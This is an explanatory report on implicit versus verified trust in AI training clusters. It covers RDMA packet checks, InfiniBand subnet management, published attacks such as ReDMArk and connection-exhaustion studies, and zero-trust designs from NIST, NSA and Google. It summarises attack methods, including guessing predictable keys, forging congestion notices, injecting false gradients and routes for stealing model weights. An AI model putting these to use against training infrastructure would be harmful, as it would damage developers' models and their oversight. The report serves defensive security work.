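# Implicit and verified trust in the internal networks of AI data centres

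## The internal networks of an AI data centre and the trust placed in them

An AI data centre houses the computers on which companies train and run large AI models. Its core is the training cluster, where several internal networks join thousands of accelerators into effectively one machine. Accelerators are the chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of training. NVIDIA is the leading maker of these chips, and the reference design in its guide for cloud operators, *Data Center Architecture*, allows up to 64 blocks of 1,152 GPUs, or 73,728 in all.

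Machines inside such a cluster mostly rely on implicit trust, which means they accept each other's traffic because of where it comes from, without proof of who sent it or what the sender is allowed to do. Zero trust is a security design in which being on the internal network gives no permission, so the system must authenticate and authorise every connection. Training clusters inherited their implicit trust from scientific supercomputers, and it has lasted partly because of what their networks have to carry.

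### One training step, network by network

NVIDIA's design has four networks. The front-end network connects servers to storage, users and other services. The scale-out network joins servers and racks into one training cluster, using Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking standard from supercomputing. The scale-up network connects accelerators within a server or rack at very high speed; NVIDIA's version is NVLink. A separate management network lets administrators configure and repair the equipment.

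The speeds of these networks differ enormously, but the differences are hard to see in published figures because some use bits and others bytes, and some count one direction and others both. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, its current rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA lists NVLink at 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) per GPU. If that figure counts both directions, as the company's earlier ones did, it equals 12 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way. Older documents give 3.6 TB/s; *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported the reduction at the end of October. The rack's servers are trays of four GPUs, and each tray has four scale-out paths of 1.6 Tb/s and one front-end path of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The management figure below comes from the previous generation's rack design.

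| Network | What it joins | What it carries during training | Speed each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end | Servers, storage, users, other services | Training data, checkpoints, job control | 800 Gb/s per tray |
| Scale-out | Servers and racks | Gradients and activations between racks | 1.6 Tb/s per GPU |
| Scale-up | The 72 GPUs of one rack | Gradients and activations within the rack | 12 Tb/s per GPU |
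| Management | Control ports of servers, switches and power equipment | Power control, repair, monitoring | 1 Gb/s per tray |

A training step begins when servers fetch the next batch of training data from storage over the front-end network. For text, this load is light because a batch of ten million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) takes up only 40 megabytes at four bytes per token.

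The accelerators then compute, and because no single one can hold a large model, they exchange intermediate results, called activations. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how training produces network traffic, gives the size of these activations as *B* × *T* × *d* × *s*, where *B* is the number of sequences in the batch, *T* the number of tokens per sequence, *d* the width of the model's internal representation and *s* the number of bytes per value. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens in a model of width 16,384, at two bytes per value, this is about 268 megabytes. Accelerators that share the work of a single layer exchange such data many times per step, so engineers usually place them in the same rack, on the scale-up network. When one group of layers passes its results to the next, the data may cross the scale-out network instead.

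Each accelerator then works out gradients, which are numbers showing how every parameter of the model should change to reduce its error. Large clusters train many copies of the model at once on different data, so the accelerators must add up the gradients from all the copies. This exchange is a collective operation, which all the participating accelerators must finish before training continues. The most common kind is the all-reduce, after which every participant holds the same total. In one standard method, the accelerators form a ring and pass partial sums around it until each holds the finished total for one slice of the gradients. They then pass the finished slices around the ring until every accelerator has all of them. With *N* accelerators and gradients of size *S*, each accelerator sends 2*S*(*N* − 1)/*N*, which is nearly 2*S* for large *N*.

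A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of gradients. If the 72 GPUs of a rack divide the model evenly, each holds about 28 gigabytes of gradients and must combine them with those of its counterparts in other racks. Each GPU therefore sends about 56 gigabytes per step, which takes 0.28 seconds at 1.6 Tb/s if nothing slows the transfer. Engineers hide part of that time behind computation, but Avesani and colleagues cite several studies in which communication takes a significant share of training time and sometimes becomes the main bottleneck, so hardware makers have moved some of the arithmetic into the network. The NVLink switches of Vera Rubin do part of the summing, which means they read and alter the data passing through them. NVIDIA says summing in the switch can cut all-reduce traffic by up to half.

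The cluster also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the other state needed to resume after a failure. Checkpoints go back over the front-end network to storage. They are typically several times the size of the weights alone, so for text models they load that network much more than the training data does.

The management network takes no part in the computation, but it reaches all the equipment. In the design for a smaller Rubin system in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, it connects the control ports of servers, switches, storage appliances and the power distribution units in the racks. Each server's control port belongs to a small separate computer that can restart the server regardless of what its main operating system is doing. Some administrative traffic uses a different network. In the same design, the job scheduler, which assigns work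 to servers, sends its traffic over the front-end Ethernet, where it is logically separated from storage traffic.

### How one machine writes into another's memory

Ordinary network software could not keep up with these rates. Normally, the sending operating system copies a program's data and passes it to the network card, and the receiving operating system copies it again for the destination program. In a Vera Rubin rack, two GPUs share one central processor, and at full speed their scale-out links send and receive a combined 800 GB/s. Making one extra copy of that data would take 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, because every byte must be read and written, but NVIDIA rates the processor's memory at up to 1.2 TB/s.

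Training clusters avoid the copying with remote direct memory access (RDMA), by which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its operating system. The memory in question can be a GPU's own as well as the server's, as the cloud provider Oracle notes in an account of how it secures its clusters. A transfer goes roughly as follows:

1. The receiving program registers a region of memory with its network card. The operating system fixes that region in place so that it cannot move, and the card records where it is and what others may do there (read, write or both). The card's software returns a key, which is a number that stands for this permission.
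2. The two programs exchange details, often over an ordinary connection. The sender learns the address of the region, its length and the key.
3. The sending program gives its own card an instruction: take these bytes from here and write them to that address, with this key.
4. The sending card reads the bytes from memory and transmits them. The receiving card looks up the key, checks that the address falls within the registered region, and writes the bytes there.

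The operating system takes part in the first step and usually in the second. After that, data moves without it, and the same registration can serve for millions of transfers. This makes RDMA fast, but it also removes the usual place for a security check. In *High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn that direct memory access between machines may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and so lose its protections. The only protections left are those that the network cards and switches enforce.

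RDMA began on InfiniBand, but many clusters now run it on Ethernet, using RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). Oracle built its first large GPU clusters on RoCE, largely because operators already understood Ethernet and had many established practices for securing it. Oracle later added InfiniBand and found far less public guidance on securing it when customers control the servers.

### The perimeter model

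Training clusters inherited the perimeter model, which puts checks at the boundary between the internal network and the outside world and lets traffic inside move more or less freely. Guo and colleagues describe this model in a typical supercomputer, which they divide into four zones for computing, storage, management and access. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, and users log in and prove who they are there. The management services sit on networks with no route beyond the edge of the system, so only machines inside can reach them.

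There were good reasons to build supercomputers like this. A single organisation usually owned and ran the whole machine. Its users were known people with accounts, who might be careless but had little reason to attack each other. According to Oracle, InfiniBand's designers had in mind systems with many users but no hostile ones, "inside a single trusted administrative domain". Performance also came first. Guo and colleagues observe that users may value security only so far as it does not noticeably slow their work, and that most supercomputing sites put their resources into speed over security tools. Even at the boundary, sites often do without a conventional firewall on the machines that transfer data in and out, because it would reduce throughput.

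Trusting machines inside the network leaves the system exposed once someone gets past the boundary. Guo and colleagues point out that, depending on configuration, someone with administrator rights on one computing server may have them on every machine in the system. Most of these file systems rely on each connected server to enforce who may read what, so a rogue machine that manages to connect gains complete control of the data in the file system. It can also forge packets on the high-speed network. A network with few internal checks does little to stop lateral movement, which is an intruder's spread from one compromised machine to others on the same internal network.

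In May 2026, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* went beyond general advice and announced the final version of a companion document, which adapts 60 of the agency's standard security controls to supercomputers. NIST calls the guidance "performance-conscious", so performance is still a priority.

The original reasons for trusting the internal network apply to some clusters more than others. They mostly still hold for a company that trains models on hardware it owns, in a building it controls, but they are weaker for a cloud provider. Oracle, for example, rents out whole servers on which the customer has full administrator rights, so its engineers had to assume that a customer might use those rights to attack the network itself.

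### Accepting a server by its port, or by its identity

In the simplest arrangement, when a technician installs a new server in a rack and connects it to the scale-out network, the switch port is already live and assigned to a particular cluster. The server can send traffic immediately, and the other machines accept it as part of the cluster solely because it is connected to an approved port. This is the simplest form of implicit trust, and it is only as reliable as the controls over who can reach the port and what runs on the connected machine.

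On its RoCE clusters, Oracle instead gives a new server no network access until it authenticates through 802.1X, a standard method by which a device presents credentials before a switch port opens to it. The switch then places the port in whichever cluster Oracle's control system has assigned the server to. The systems that make the decision are outside the network they protect. This is verified trust because the server gets in by proving its identity and because a separate record shows where it belongs. InfiniBand has no equivalent check at the port.

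This kind of verification covers only the moment a server joins the network. If an intruder takes over the server an hour later, the port stays open, and other machines in the cluster cannot tell from the login whether the server should be sending a given message. Zero trust requires proof on each connection, which is much more demanding on a network where a single training step moves tens of gigabytes per GPU.

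### What an attacker could gain, and who the attackers are

The most valuable thing inside a training cluster is usually the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, says that the weights of a leading model are the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of investment and are easy to use once stolen. It adds that their size helps defenders, since terabytes are hard to move out unnoticed. This is true, but size may offer less protection on internal links than it suggests. The trillion-parameter model above has 2 terabytes of weights, which would cross one tray's front-end link in 20 seconds. Even the 1 Gb/s management port could carry them in about four and a half hours, and IAPS lists management networks among the routes a thief might take.

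Training data is a second target. It may include licensed, private or personal material, and it is kept in the shared storage that a rogue machine could read.

An attacker might instead want to damage the model while leaving the run apparently healthy. If a false contribution enters a collective operation such as an all-reduce before the summing, every copy of the model receives the same wrong total and makes the same wrong update. The copies still agree with each other, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The integrity of the run therefore depends on every participant contributing correct values to the sum. It is harder to say whether an attacker could also use this method to steer the model in a chosen direction.

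Availability is the easiest property to attack. No participant in a collective operation can continue until all have finished, so one server that stalls or floods the network can leave thousands of accelerators idle.

Four kinds of attacker could threaten these things, and they start from different positions:

- A compromised server is a legitimate machine that an intruder has taken over, for instance through a flaw in its software or a malicious download. The intruder holds whatever credentials and network access the machine already had.
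- A malicious tenant is a customer or team with a rightful place on shared hardware who uses it to reach the work of others. On rented whole servers, such a tenant begins with administrator rights and can probe the network card at leisure.
- A tap on a cable or switch lets an attacker read traffic in transit, and perhaps change it, without controlling any server. IAPS warns that tampering can happen before installation, with cables among the components at risk.
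- An insider is an employee or contractor who abuses legitimate access, such as an administrator who can reconfigure switches or read from storage.

The defences against taps, compromised servers, malicious customers and insiders only partly overlap. Encryption between servers would defeat most taps but does not protect against a compromised server, which holds the keys to its own connections. Strict separation of tenants contains a malicious customer, but an administrator can still change the boundaries. Insiders are difficult for any scheme that relies on proof of identity, because their credentials are genuine.

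## What the training network accepts without proof

RDMA bypasses the operating system, so only the receiving network card checks incoming packets. The card writes a packet's data into memory if a few numbers in the packet match those in its own tables, a check that does not establish who sent the packet.

### The fields of an RDMA packet

InfiniBand and RoCE put essentially the same packet inside different outer headers. InfiniBand's header uses local addresses that are valid only within that network. The current version of RoCE uses ordinary internet headers, which let routers carry the packet from one network to another, as Avesani and colleagues explain. The table shows the main fields of an RDMA write.

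| Field | Size | What the receiving card checks |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Varies | It matches the address on record for the connection |
| Partition key | 16 bits | It matches an entry in the card's partition table |
| Connection number | 24 bits | It belongs to an open connection on this card |
| Sequence number | 24 bits | It is the next one the card expects |
| Remote key | 32 bits | It covers a registered region that this connection may use |
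| Memory address and length | 64 and 32 bits | They fall within that region |
| Checksum | 32 bits | It agrees with the contents of the packet |

*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes the order in which a card makes most of these checks. The card verifies the checksum, looks up the connection, compares the sequence number with its own counter, and only then checks the remote key and the address. A simpler operation, the RDMA send, needs no remote key because the card puts the data in a buffer that the receiving program has already set aside.

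The partition key matters mainly on InfiniBand, where a partition is a group of machines that the network allows to communicate only with each other. Fifteen of the key's 16 bits identify the partition. The other bit marks the sender as a full or limited member, and two limited members cannot exchange packets. The switch next to a server can also check the key, if the operator turns that on. But in a cluster that runs one large training job, all the servers usually need to share a partition, so the key doesn't protect them from each other.

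The connection number identifies the receiver's end of a connection, which InfiniBand calls a queue pair. The packet does not include the number of the sender's end, so the receiving card identifies the sender only by its source address. If two programs on the same server send to the same connection, the receiver cannot tell their packets apart.

### Why a matching key is not proof

According to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide, last updated in May 2025, these keys play no part in cryptographic operations and "serve as access tokens".

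Anyone who sees a remote key can put it in a packet of their own, because the key is the same in every packet that uses it and travels in clear text next to the data. The sequence number changes, but it only counts upwards, so an eavesdropper can predict it. In a cryptographic scheme, the sender instead uses a secret to compute a tag for each message and never sends the secret. An eavesdropper who records a thousand messages with their tags still cannot produce a valid tag for a new one.

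Even the keys exchanged at the start of a connection are often readable in transit. Xing, Hsu and colleagues note in *Bedrock* that the standard connection software sends them unencrypted, although applications can arrange a secure exchange themselves. The checksum is designed to catch accidental damage and doesn't protect against deliberate changes. The method for computing it is public, so an attacker who alters a packet can attach a new checksum.

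The keys still stop faulty programs from writing over each other's memory, and they block attackers who lack the key, though they have no effect on an attacker who has it. NVIDIA points out that its cards enforce the remote key in silicon, and that even an intruder with full control of the server cannot switch the check off.

Programs could limit the damage from a leaked key by using memory windows, a feature that can tie the key to a single connection, but few appear to do so. Xing and colleagues examined 13 publicly available RDMA systems, and none used memory windows.

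### The subnet manager

An InfiniBand network depends on a program called the subnet manager for all its configuration. It discovers the machines and switches, gives each one its local address, works out the routes between them and writes the partition tables into cards and switches. This central control has security benefits. For example, a server cannot choose its own partition, and an application can only pick from the partition table entries that the subnet manager has given its card.

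The subnet manager sends its instructions over the network it controls, to the same cards that carry the training traffic. Partition checks do not apply to these packets. NVIDIA calls impersonation of the subnet manager one of the main threats to an InfiniBand network. An attacker who impersonated it could change partitions or routes, and so undo the separation that the rest of the design relies on.

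The main protection is another access token, a management key that the subnet manager gives each device. The device rejects any configuration packet without this key. However, a device set to the lowest protection level will disclose its key to a machine that requests it. A device also stops enforcing the key if it reports a wrong key and gets no answer within a set period. This time limit was originally meant to help a network recover after its subnet manager fails. Operators can make the period infinite, but they then lose the automatic recovery.

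By default, the subnet manager also has to accept much of what devices report about themselves without proof. Each card reports its identity number and whether it is a server's card or a switch. NVIDIA warns that a compromised card could misreport both. The subnet manager detects duplicate identities and isolates the devices that report them, so an impostor can knock a genuine machine off the network by copying its identity number. NVIDIA's remedy is a file listing every device and the port it should be on, which the operator has to update whenever the network changes.

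Such gaps matter little among trusted users but a great deal when a customer has administrator rights. NVIDIA's cards can block the server from sending management packets, and another setting prevents a customer with full control of the server from removing the block. Oracle had to add similar protections before it could rent out InfiniBand clusters.

InfiniBand switches that sum gradients in transit also rely on tokens. In NVIDIA's system, a separate manager sets up each summing job, and the switches use a key specific to that job to recognise each other's configuration messages. These tokens therefore protect the integrity of training as well as the running of the network.

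### ReDMArk

Access tokens might be adequate if outsiders could not see or guess them, but *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) reported that three generations of Mellanox cards, ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5, produced remote keys in an easily guessed sequence. (NVIDIA bought Mellanox in 2020.) The paper left the design of actual attacks to others.

In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) built attacks on RDMA, and most later work starts from their study. They considered four attackers. The first was an ordinary user on another machine, who could run RDMA programs but not forge packets. The second had administrator rights on such a machine and could forge packets freely. The third controlled the network between two machines. The fourth was malware on the victim's own machine that used RDMA to send data out.

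The study identified ten weaknesses, implemented six attacks and proposed eight mitigations, according to the workshop talk *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021). In the list Taranov and Rothenberger published with their code, six of the ten weaknesses concern predictable values: remote keys, memory locations, connection numbers and starting sequence numbers. The other four are the lack of encryption and authentication, poor means of detecting attacks, programs that let all their connections reach the same memory, and a feature that can open a program's whole address space to RDMA.

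Two of the attacks broke into memory or connections that belonged to someone else. Three disrupted service: one forced a connection into an error state, one used up the network card's supply of connections, and one overloaded the card with requests. In the last, malware used RDMA to move data off a machine without leaving a trace. The experiments used Mellanox and Broadcom cards. Xing and colleagues report that one or two attacking machines could cut the speed at which other clients read data by a factor of eight to ten.

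If the connection number, sequence number and remote key were all random, an outsider would have to guess 24 + 24 + 32 = 80 bits for any one connection and region. Trying every combination at ten million packets a second would take nearly four billion years. When the connection number and remote key are predictable, only the 24 bits of the sequence number are left to guess. ReDMArk could try every value in 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom's, and Taranov and colleagues later did it in 1.6 seconds on a newer Mellanox card.

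The mitigations were meant to work in existing networks, and they include making the identifiers random. This would make the identifiers much harder to guess, but it would not protect against someone who can read the traffic, because the packets contain the random values.

### Later attacks and defences

ReDMArk's packet forgery required administrator rights. Taranov and colleagues showed that an ordinary user on the same server as the victim could forge packets without them, on InfiniBand as well as RoCE. The attacker could insert packets into another user's connection or one that belonged to the operating system. Encrypting the link did not prevent the attack, because both users' traffic passed through the same encrypted channel. In tests with a protocol that gives servers access to remote disks over RDMA, the researchers could overwrite data on a disk without permission to use it. They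 assumed that the users shared a network card that the operator had not divided into virtual cards, a setup more typical of a private cluster than of a public cloud.

The same paper describes two ways an attacker elsewhere on the network can disrupt connections. RDMA cards slow down when they receive a congestion notice, and nothing authenticates these notices. By forging them, the researchers slowed a connection from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04, a rate at which a GPU would need 16 days to send the 56 gigabytes of gradients in the training step described earlier. They could also forge requests to disconnect. The cards kept the connection open, but the applications accepted the request and closed it themselves. This second attack affects programs that use the standard connection software, as the remote-disk protocol does.

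An attacker may be able to slow training without forging anything. *LoRDMA* shows that short bursts of traffic can severely slow other flows several switches away. To prevent packet loss, switches normally pause incoming traffic and senders reduce their rate. The attack exploits the interaction between these two mechanisms. Training is especially vulnerable because one slow flow can delay a whole collective operation.

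An attacker can obtain information without reading or altering any packets. *Pythia* used differences in response time on a ConnectX-4 card to learn whether a victim had accessed particular data. This is probably a greater worry for databases than for training, where the participants use the same buffers at every step and the pattern of access reveals little.

Xing and colleagues moved the missing check into the network. In their system, the switch records which port each machine is connected to and drops packets whose source address does not belong to the port they came in on. To tell apart two programs on the same server, the system also uses the operating system's record of which program opened which connection. It defeats most of ReDMArk's attacks without changes to the network cards or applications. However, it needs programmable switches, and the example switch they price has a capacity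 of 3.2 Tb/s, half the scale-out bandwidth of a single Vera Rubin tray. Taranov and colleagues add that the system cannot distinguish forged congestion notices from real ones.

### Weaknesses in current hardware

Some of these problems belong to particular cards and some to the protocol, which makes a difference to how long they last.

Manufacturers can fix predictable connection numbers in new cards, or possibly with a firmware update. Taranov and colleagues tested 31 cards of five models, and all of them assigned connection numbers in sequence. The newest Mellanox model tested was the ConnectX-6 Dx, and all the cards were older than those in current AI racks, so the tests do not establish whether the newest cards share the flaw.

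The deeper weaknesses are in the packet format, so a new card that follows the same standard has them too. Unless the operator adds encryption, packets still travel in clear text, identify their sender only by address and carry their own keys. *RoCE BALBOA (2025)*, which presents an RDMA design for programmable cards, lists exposed headers and data among the protocol's security problems and describes the protocol's remote keys and sequence checks as insufficient.

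Exhaustion attacks also work on relatively recent cards. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) gave each of two containers (isolated software environments on one server) a virtual card on a BlueField-3, an NVIDIA card with its own processors. The attacker's container cut the victim's bandwidth from 26.6 Gb/s to 1.6 Gb/s while using less than 5 Gb/s itself. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (November 2026) reproduced a similar attack on a ConnectX-6. When a neighbour opened 100 connections, the victim's bandwidth fell from 91.5 Gb/s to 3.3 Gb/s, although the link was mostly idle. The card keeps details of active connections in about 2 megabytes of fast memory. The neighbour's connections pushed the victim's details out, so the card had to fetch them again from the server for each packet.

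Wang and colleagues propose a quota that refuses excess connections before the card creates them, which reduced the victim's loss from 94.5% to 0.08%. They call it containment rather than a security boundary because part of it runs inside the tenant's own program, where a determined tenant could tamper with it.

These results matter most where tenants share a card. A large training job generally takes whole servers, so no other tenant uses its cards, which leaves only attacks that arrive over the network.

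### What each attacker could do

The table applies these findings to the four attackers from the previous section. It assumes unencrypted RDMA.

| Attacker | Read | Alter | Impersonate | Disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised server | Memory that other machines have opened to it, and more if it can obtain keys | Memory it may write to, and its own share of each sum | Machines in the same partition, by using their addresses | Stall the job, forge congestion notices, overload cards |
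| Malicious tenant | Timing clues from a shared card; other tenants' memory if separation fails | Other users' connections on a card that the operator has not divided | Other users of that card; the subnet manager, if the operator has left it exposed | Starve neighbours on a shared card, congest shared switches |
| Tap on a cable or switch | Everything that passes, including keys | Packets in transit | Either end of the connection | Drop or corrupt packets |
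| Insider | Traffic or memory that a change of partition or route exposes | The network's configuration, and through it the traffic | The subnet manager, with its genuine keys | Cut off any machine |

A compromised server is the easiest place for an intruder to start, because they may not have to forge anything. The other machines in the server's job have already given it the keys to the memory it works with. The intruder can use these keys to write false gradients at the expected time and place, and every check will pass. Stealing the whole model takes more effort. If the model is divided evenly across a rack, each tray holds one-eighteenth of the weights, so the intruder must reach the memory of 17 other trays or find a complete copy in storage. Forging another machine's address could help. On their own InfiniBand cluster, Taranov and colleagues found that an administrator of one server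 could temporarily take over another's local address. The subnet manager corrected the change, but sometimes only after several seconds, which was long enough to inject packets.

Protection against a malicious tenant depends almost entirely on the partition. A tenant who rents whole servers can forge packets at will, but correctly configured switches discard any addressed to another tenant. RDMA itself adds little protection if a packet gets past the switches.

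An attacker with a tap on the network doesn't need to guess, because each packet shows the current value of every number the receiver will check. In an earlier paper that proposed an encrypted form of RDMA, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues warned that an attacker could alter program code as it crosses the network and so take control of the receiving machine. A tap on one cable would capture only a fraction of the gradients, because each cable carries part of a job's traffic, but a tap on a switch could capture far more.

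None of the four attackers in ReDMArk is an administrator of the subnet manager. An administrator would not need to defeat the access tokens, because the role includes issuing them.

### Laboratory attacks and actual thefts

All the attacks described here are research demonstrations. They show that the protocol and the tested cards allow these attacks and, in some cases, how quickly the attacks work. They are not evidence that anyone has stolen a model or training data over a training network.

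A lack of reported cases would not be very reassuring, because RDMA leaves little evidence of misuse. When one machine reads another's memory over RDMA, the second machine's processor takes no part, so its ordinary logs don't record the read. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* names these unauditable accesses as one of the main obstacles to building secure systems on RDMA. NVIDIA's cards and switches report certain violations, such as a wrong partition or management key, but a thief who presents the right key would not trigger these reports.

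## How zero trust decides whether to allow a connection

Zero trust requires authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which establishes whether they may have what they request. An RDMA card, by contrast, only compares numbers. The standard account, the NIST publication *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), traces the idea to the Jericho Forum, an industry group that in 2004 publicised the weakness of relying on a single boundary. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

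### NIST's tenets and the path of a request

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, shortened here:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication must be secure, wherever on the network it comes from.
3. Permission covers one resource for one session, with no more privileges than the task needs.
4. The policy is dynamic. It can consider the requester's identity, the state of its machine and its recent behaviour.
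5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its machines and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the system keeps re-evaluating them afterwards.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about machines, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policy.

Rose and colleagues describe these as an ideal that a real system may not fully reach. They also allow the system to have evaluated a requester only "sometime recently", rather than immediately before each transaction.

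Three components handle a request. The policy engine makes the decision, the policy administrator carries it out, and the enforcement point allows or blocks the connection. Suppose a server wants to read from a database:

1. The enforcement point in front of the database receives the request and passes it to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine.
2. The engine compares the request with the policy and with what it knows about the server, then records its decision.
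3. If the answer is yes, the administrator creates any credentials the session needs and instructs the enforcement point to open the path. Otherwise the path stays closed.
4. The enforcement point monitors the open connection. The administrator can order it to close the connection later, for example after a time limit or a security alert.

The engine may evaluate each request alone or compare it with the requester's history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If that account suddenly opens more than 100, an engine that keeps a history can raise an alert, but one that evaluates each request alone may not detect anything unusual, because the officer has permission to open each record.

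These components should communicate over a control network that is logically separate from the one carrying ordinary data, and that ordinary machines cannot reach directly. InfiniBand fits this requirement poorly, since its subnet manager sends instructions over the network it controls.

The position of the enforcement point determines how much implicit trust remains. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport checkpoint, after which staff treat everyone in the boarding area as safe. The area behind an enforcement point is an implicit trust zone because the enforcement point can't control what happens there. The remedy is to make each zone as small as possible by moving enforcement points closer to the resources. In a conventional training cluster, thousands of servers may share one zone.

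### Practical guidance since 2020

NIST followed its architecture with a practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), which describes 19 example systems that the team built in a laboratory with products from 24 technology companies. Their design requires the resource as well as the requester to prove its identity, when it first comes online and periodically afterwards. This matters in training, where every server both sends and receives data.

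The US National Security Agency (NSA) has since published more detailed instructions. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the 152 activities in the US military's zero-trust strategy into five phases. NSA has published guidelines for the first three, which contain 91 of them. NSA's principles include assuming that an intruder is already inside, denying access by default, and inspecting and logging all traffic.

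NSA's *Capability 5.1* recommends that an organisation first map which systems communicate, then write rules that permit only approved connections. The rules cover software and machines as well as people, and may grant a privilege only for as long as a task lasts. Programs that call each other should use encrypted channels such as mutual TLS, a form of the secure-website protocol in which both ends present certificates.

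Both sets of guidance are voluntary and mainly concern conventional office IT, so applying them to a training network takes some interpretation. Mapping which machines need to communicate should be easier in a training network than in an office. An office may have to watch its traffic for weeks to find out, but a cluster's job scheduler already has a record of which servers it has assigned to each job.

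### How Google's servers identify each other

Each workload (a running program or task) needs its own identity, because a server cannot type in a password. This identity is usually a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key. The workload proves the certificate is its own by using the matching private key, which it keeps secret.

Google uses this approach in an internal system called BeyondProd. As Google described it in 2024, a scheduler called Borg places each workload on a machine and gives the workload a certificate. A machine can host workloads only if it has passed verified boot, a start-up check that its software carries valid signatures. Before deployment, another check confirms that a second engineer reviewed the code and that Google's build system produced the program. The certificate therefore identifies an approved program on a checked machine, wherever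 that machine is on the network.

Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) explains the protocol that the workloads use to authenticate each other, known as ALTS. A connection works roughly as follows:

1. The caller sends its certificate. The receiver checks the signature, checks that the issuer had the right to issue that identity, and looks for the certificate on a list of revoked ones.
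2. The receiver replies with its own certificate, and the caller checks it in the same way.
3. Each side combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both arrive at the same session keys, which never cross the network, and each proves to the other that it has done so.
4. From then on, every block of data carries a tag computed with a session key. Both sides also count messages, so a repeated or out-of-order message fails the check.

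Each service has a policy that lists which callers it accepts, so a caller that proves its identity may still be refused. A production storage service might accept the production version of a web application but refuse a developer's test version of the same program. For personal data, the caller must also present a short-lived ticket showing which user made the request. If any check fails, the service refuses the connection. An intruder who takes over the web application therefore cannot use its identity to reach services that do not list it.

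When an organisation first turns on denial by default, missing rules can easily block legitimate traffic. Google found it easier to have services log violations at first and block them later.

Borg replaced workload certificates about every two days in 2017, which limited how long a stolen one was useful. The authentication in the first three steps takes a lot of computation, so Google keeps connections open for a long time and authenticates rarely, computing only the tags continuously.

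### A job with 512 accelerators

The same sequence can work for a training job. At four accelerators per server, a job with 512 of them needs 128 servers.

1. A user logs in and submits the job. The policy engine checks whether this user may have the accelerators, read the training data and write checkpoints to the chosen storage.
2. The scheduler selects 128 servers. Each proves its identity and, if its hardware supports attestation, what software it is running.
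3. The policy administrator gives each server a short-lived certificate for this job. It also sets the enforcement points to let the 128 servers exchange RDMA traffic with each other and reach the job's storage. All other connections stay blocked.
4. The servers obtain encryption keys, either by authenticating to each other or from a key service that has checked their certificates.
5. During training, the sending network card adds a tag to each packet, computed from the key, the contents and a counter. The receiving card repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the tag is wrong.
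6. If a server fails, its replacement goes through the same checks, and the administrator removes the old server's permissions and keys. When the job ends, it removes them all.

The enforcement points should not depend on the servers' own operating systems, because an intruder or tenant with administrator rights could turn them off. One alternative is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors that can enforce rules the host server cannot change. *Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center* (Newburn, 2023), by an NVIDIA engineer, proposed using DPUs to control access to storage. In this design, the scheduler reports which user is on which server, and the DPU holds the credentials so that the less trusted server never receives them.

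The system decides whether to allow a job's connections only when the job starts or its membership changes, so it can take seconds to weigh identity, policy and the condition of a machine. Every packet must then be shown to belong to an approved connection. With packets of 4,096 bytes, a 1.6 Tb/s path carries about 49 million packets a second at full speed, so 512 such paths carry 25 billion. By comparison, Google's entire production system made on the order of ten billion calls a second in 2017. No policy engine could consider each packet separately, but a network card can check a packet's tag with a fixed calculation, without consulting any policy.

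Google already divides the work this way for its cloud customers' virtual machines. According to Google's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, each pair of communicating host machines agrees on a session key over a channel protected by ALTS and uses it to encrypt the traffic between them. ALTS can offload the encryption to network cards that support it.

Data can be authenticated without being encrypted. In 2017, Google by default did not encrypt traffic between services within one building and only added authentication tags, which were enough to expose forged or altered data. By 2025, ALTS encrypted all traffic by default. In a training cluster, tags alone would stop someone with a tap on a cable from injecting gradients, but encryption is also needed to stop them from reading the model.

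### Which tenets survive

The principle that location gives no permission applies almost fully inside an AI data centre's network. A machine connected to an approved port can send packets, but without the key it cannot produce valid tags, so the other servers' network cards discard its packets. Denying connections by default also works well, because a job's members rarely need to communicate with anything except each other, their storage and a few control services.

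Per-session permission can still work if a whole training job counts as one session, but that session can last for weeks. In ALTS, workloads check the revocation list when they set up a connection, so revoking a certificate does not necessarily close connections that are already open. A training cluster would therefore need to replace its keys regularly during a job and give new ones only to servers that are still approved.

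Continuous re-evaluation is riskier here than in an office, where wrongly cutting off a laptop inconveniences one person. Wrongly cutting off one server in this job stops all 512 accelerators. An operator may reasonably want a person to confirm some alerts before the system acts on them. This keeps false alarms from stopping the job but gives a real intruder more time.

Zero trust is weakest at inspecting the content of traffic. Rose and colleagues accept that much encrypted traffic is unreadable to monitoring tools, and suggest analysing its metadata instead, such as who is communicating with whom and when. This could work unusually well for training, where the same servers exchange similar amounts of data at every step. Metadata would reveal a server that began sending terabytes to a new destination, but not one that sent false gradients of the usual size to the usual place. Even if a monitor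 could read the gradients, it would have no independent record of the correct values.

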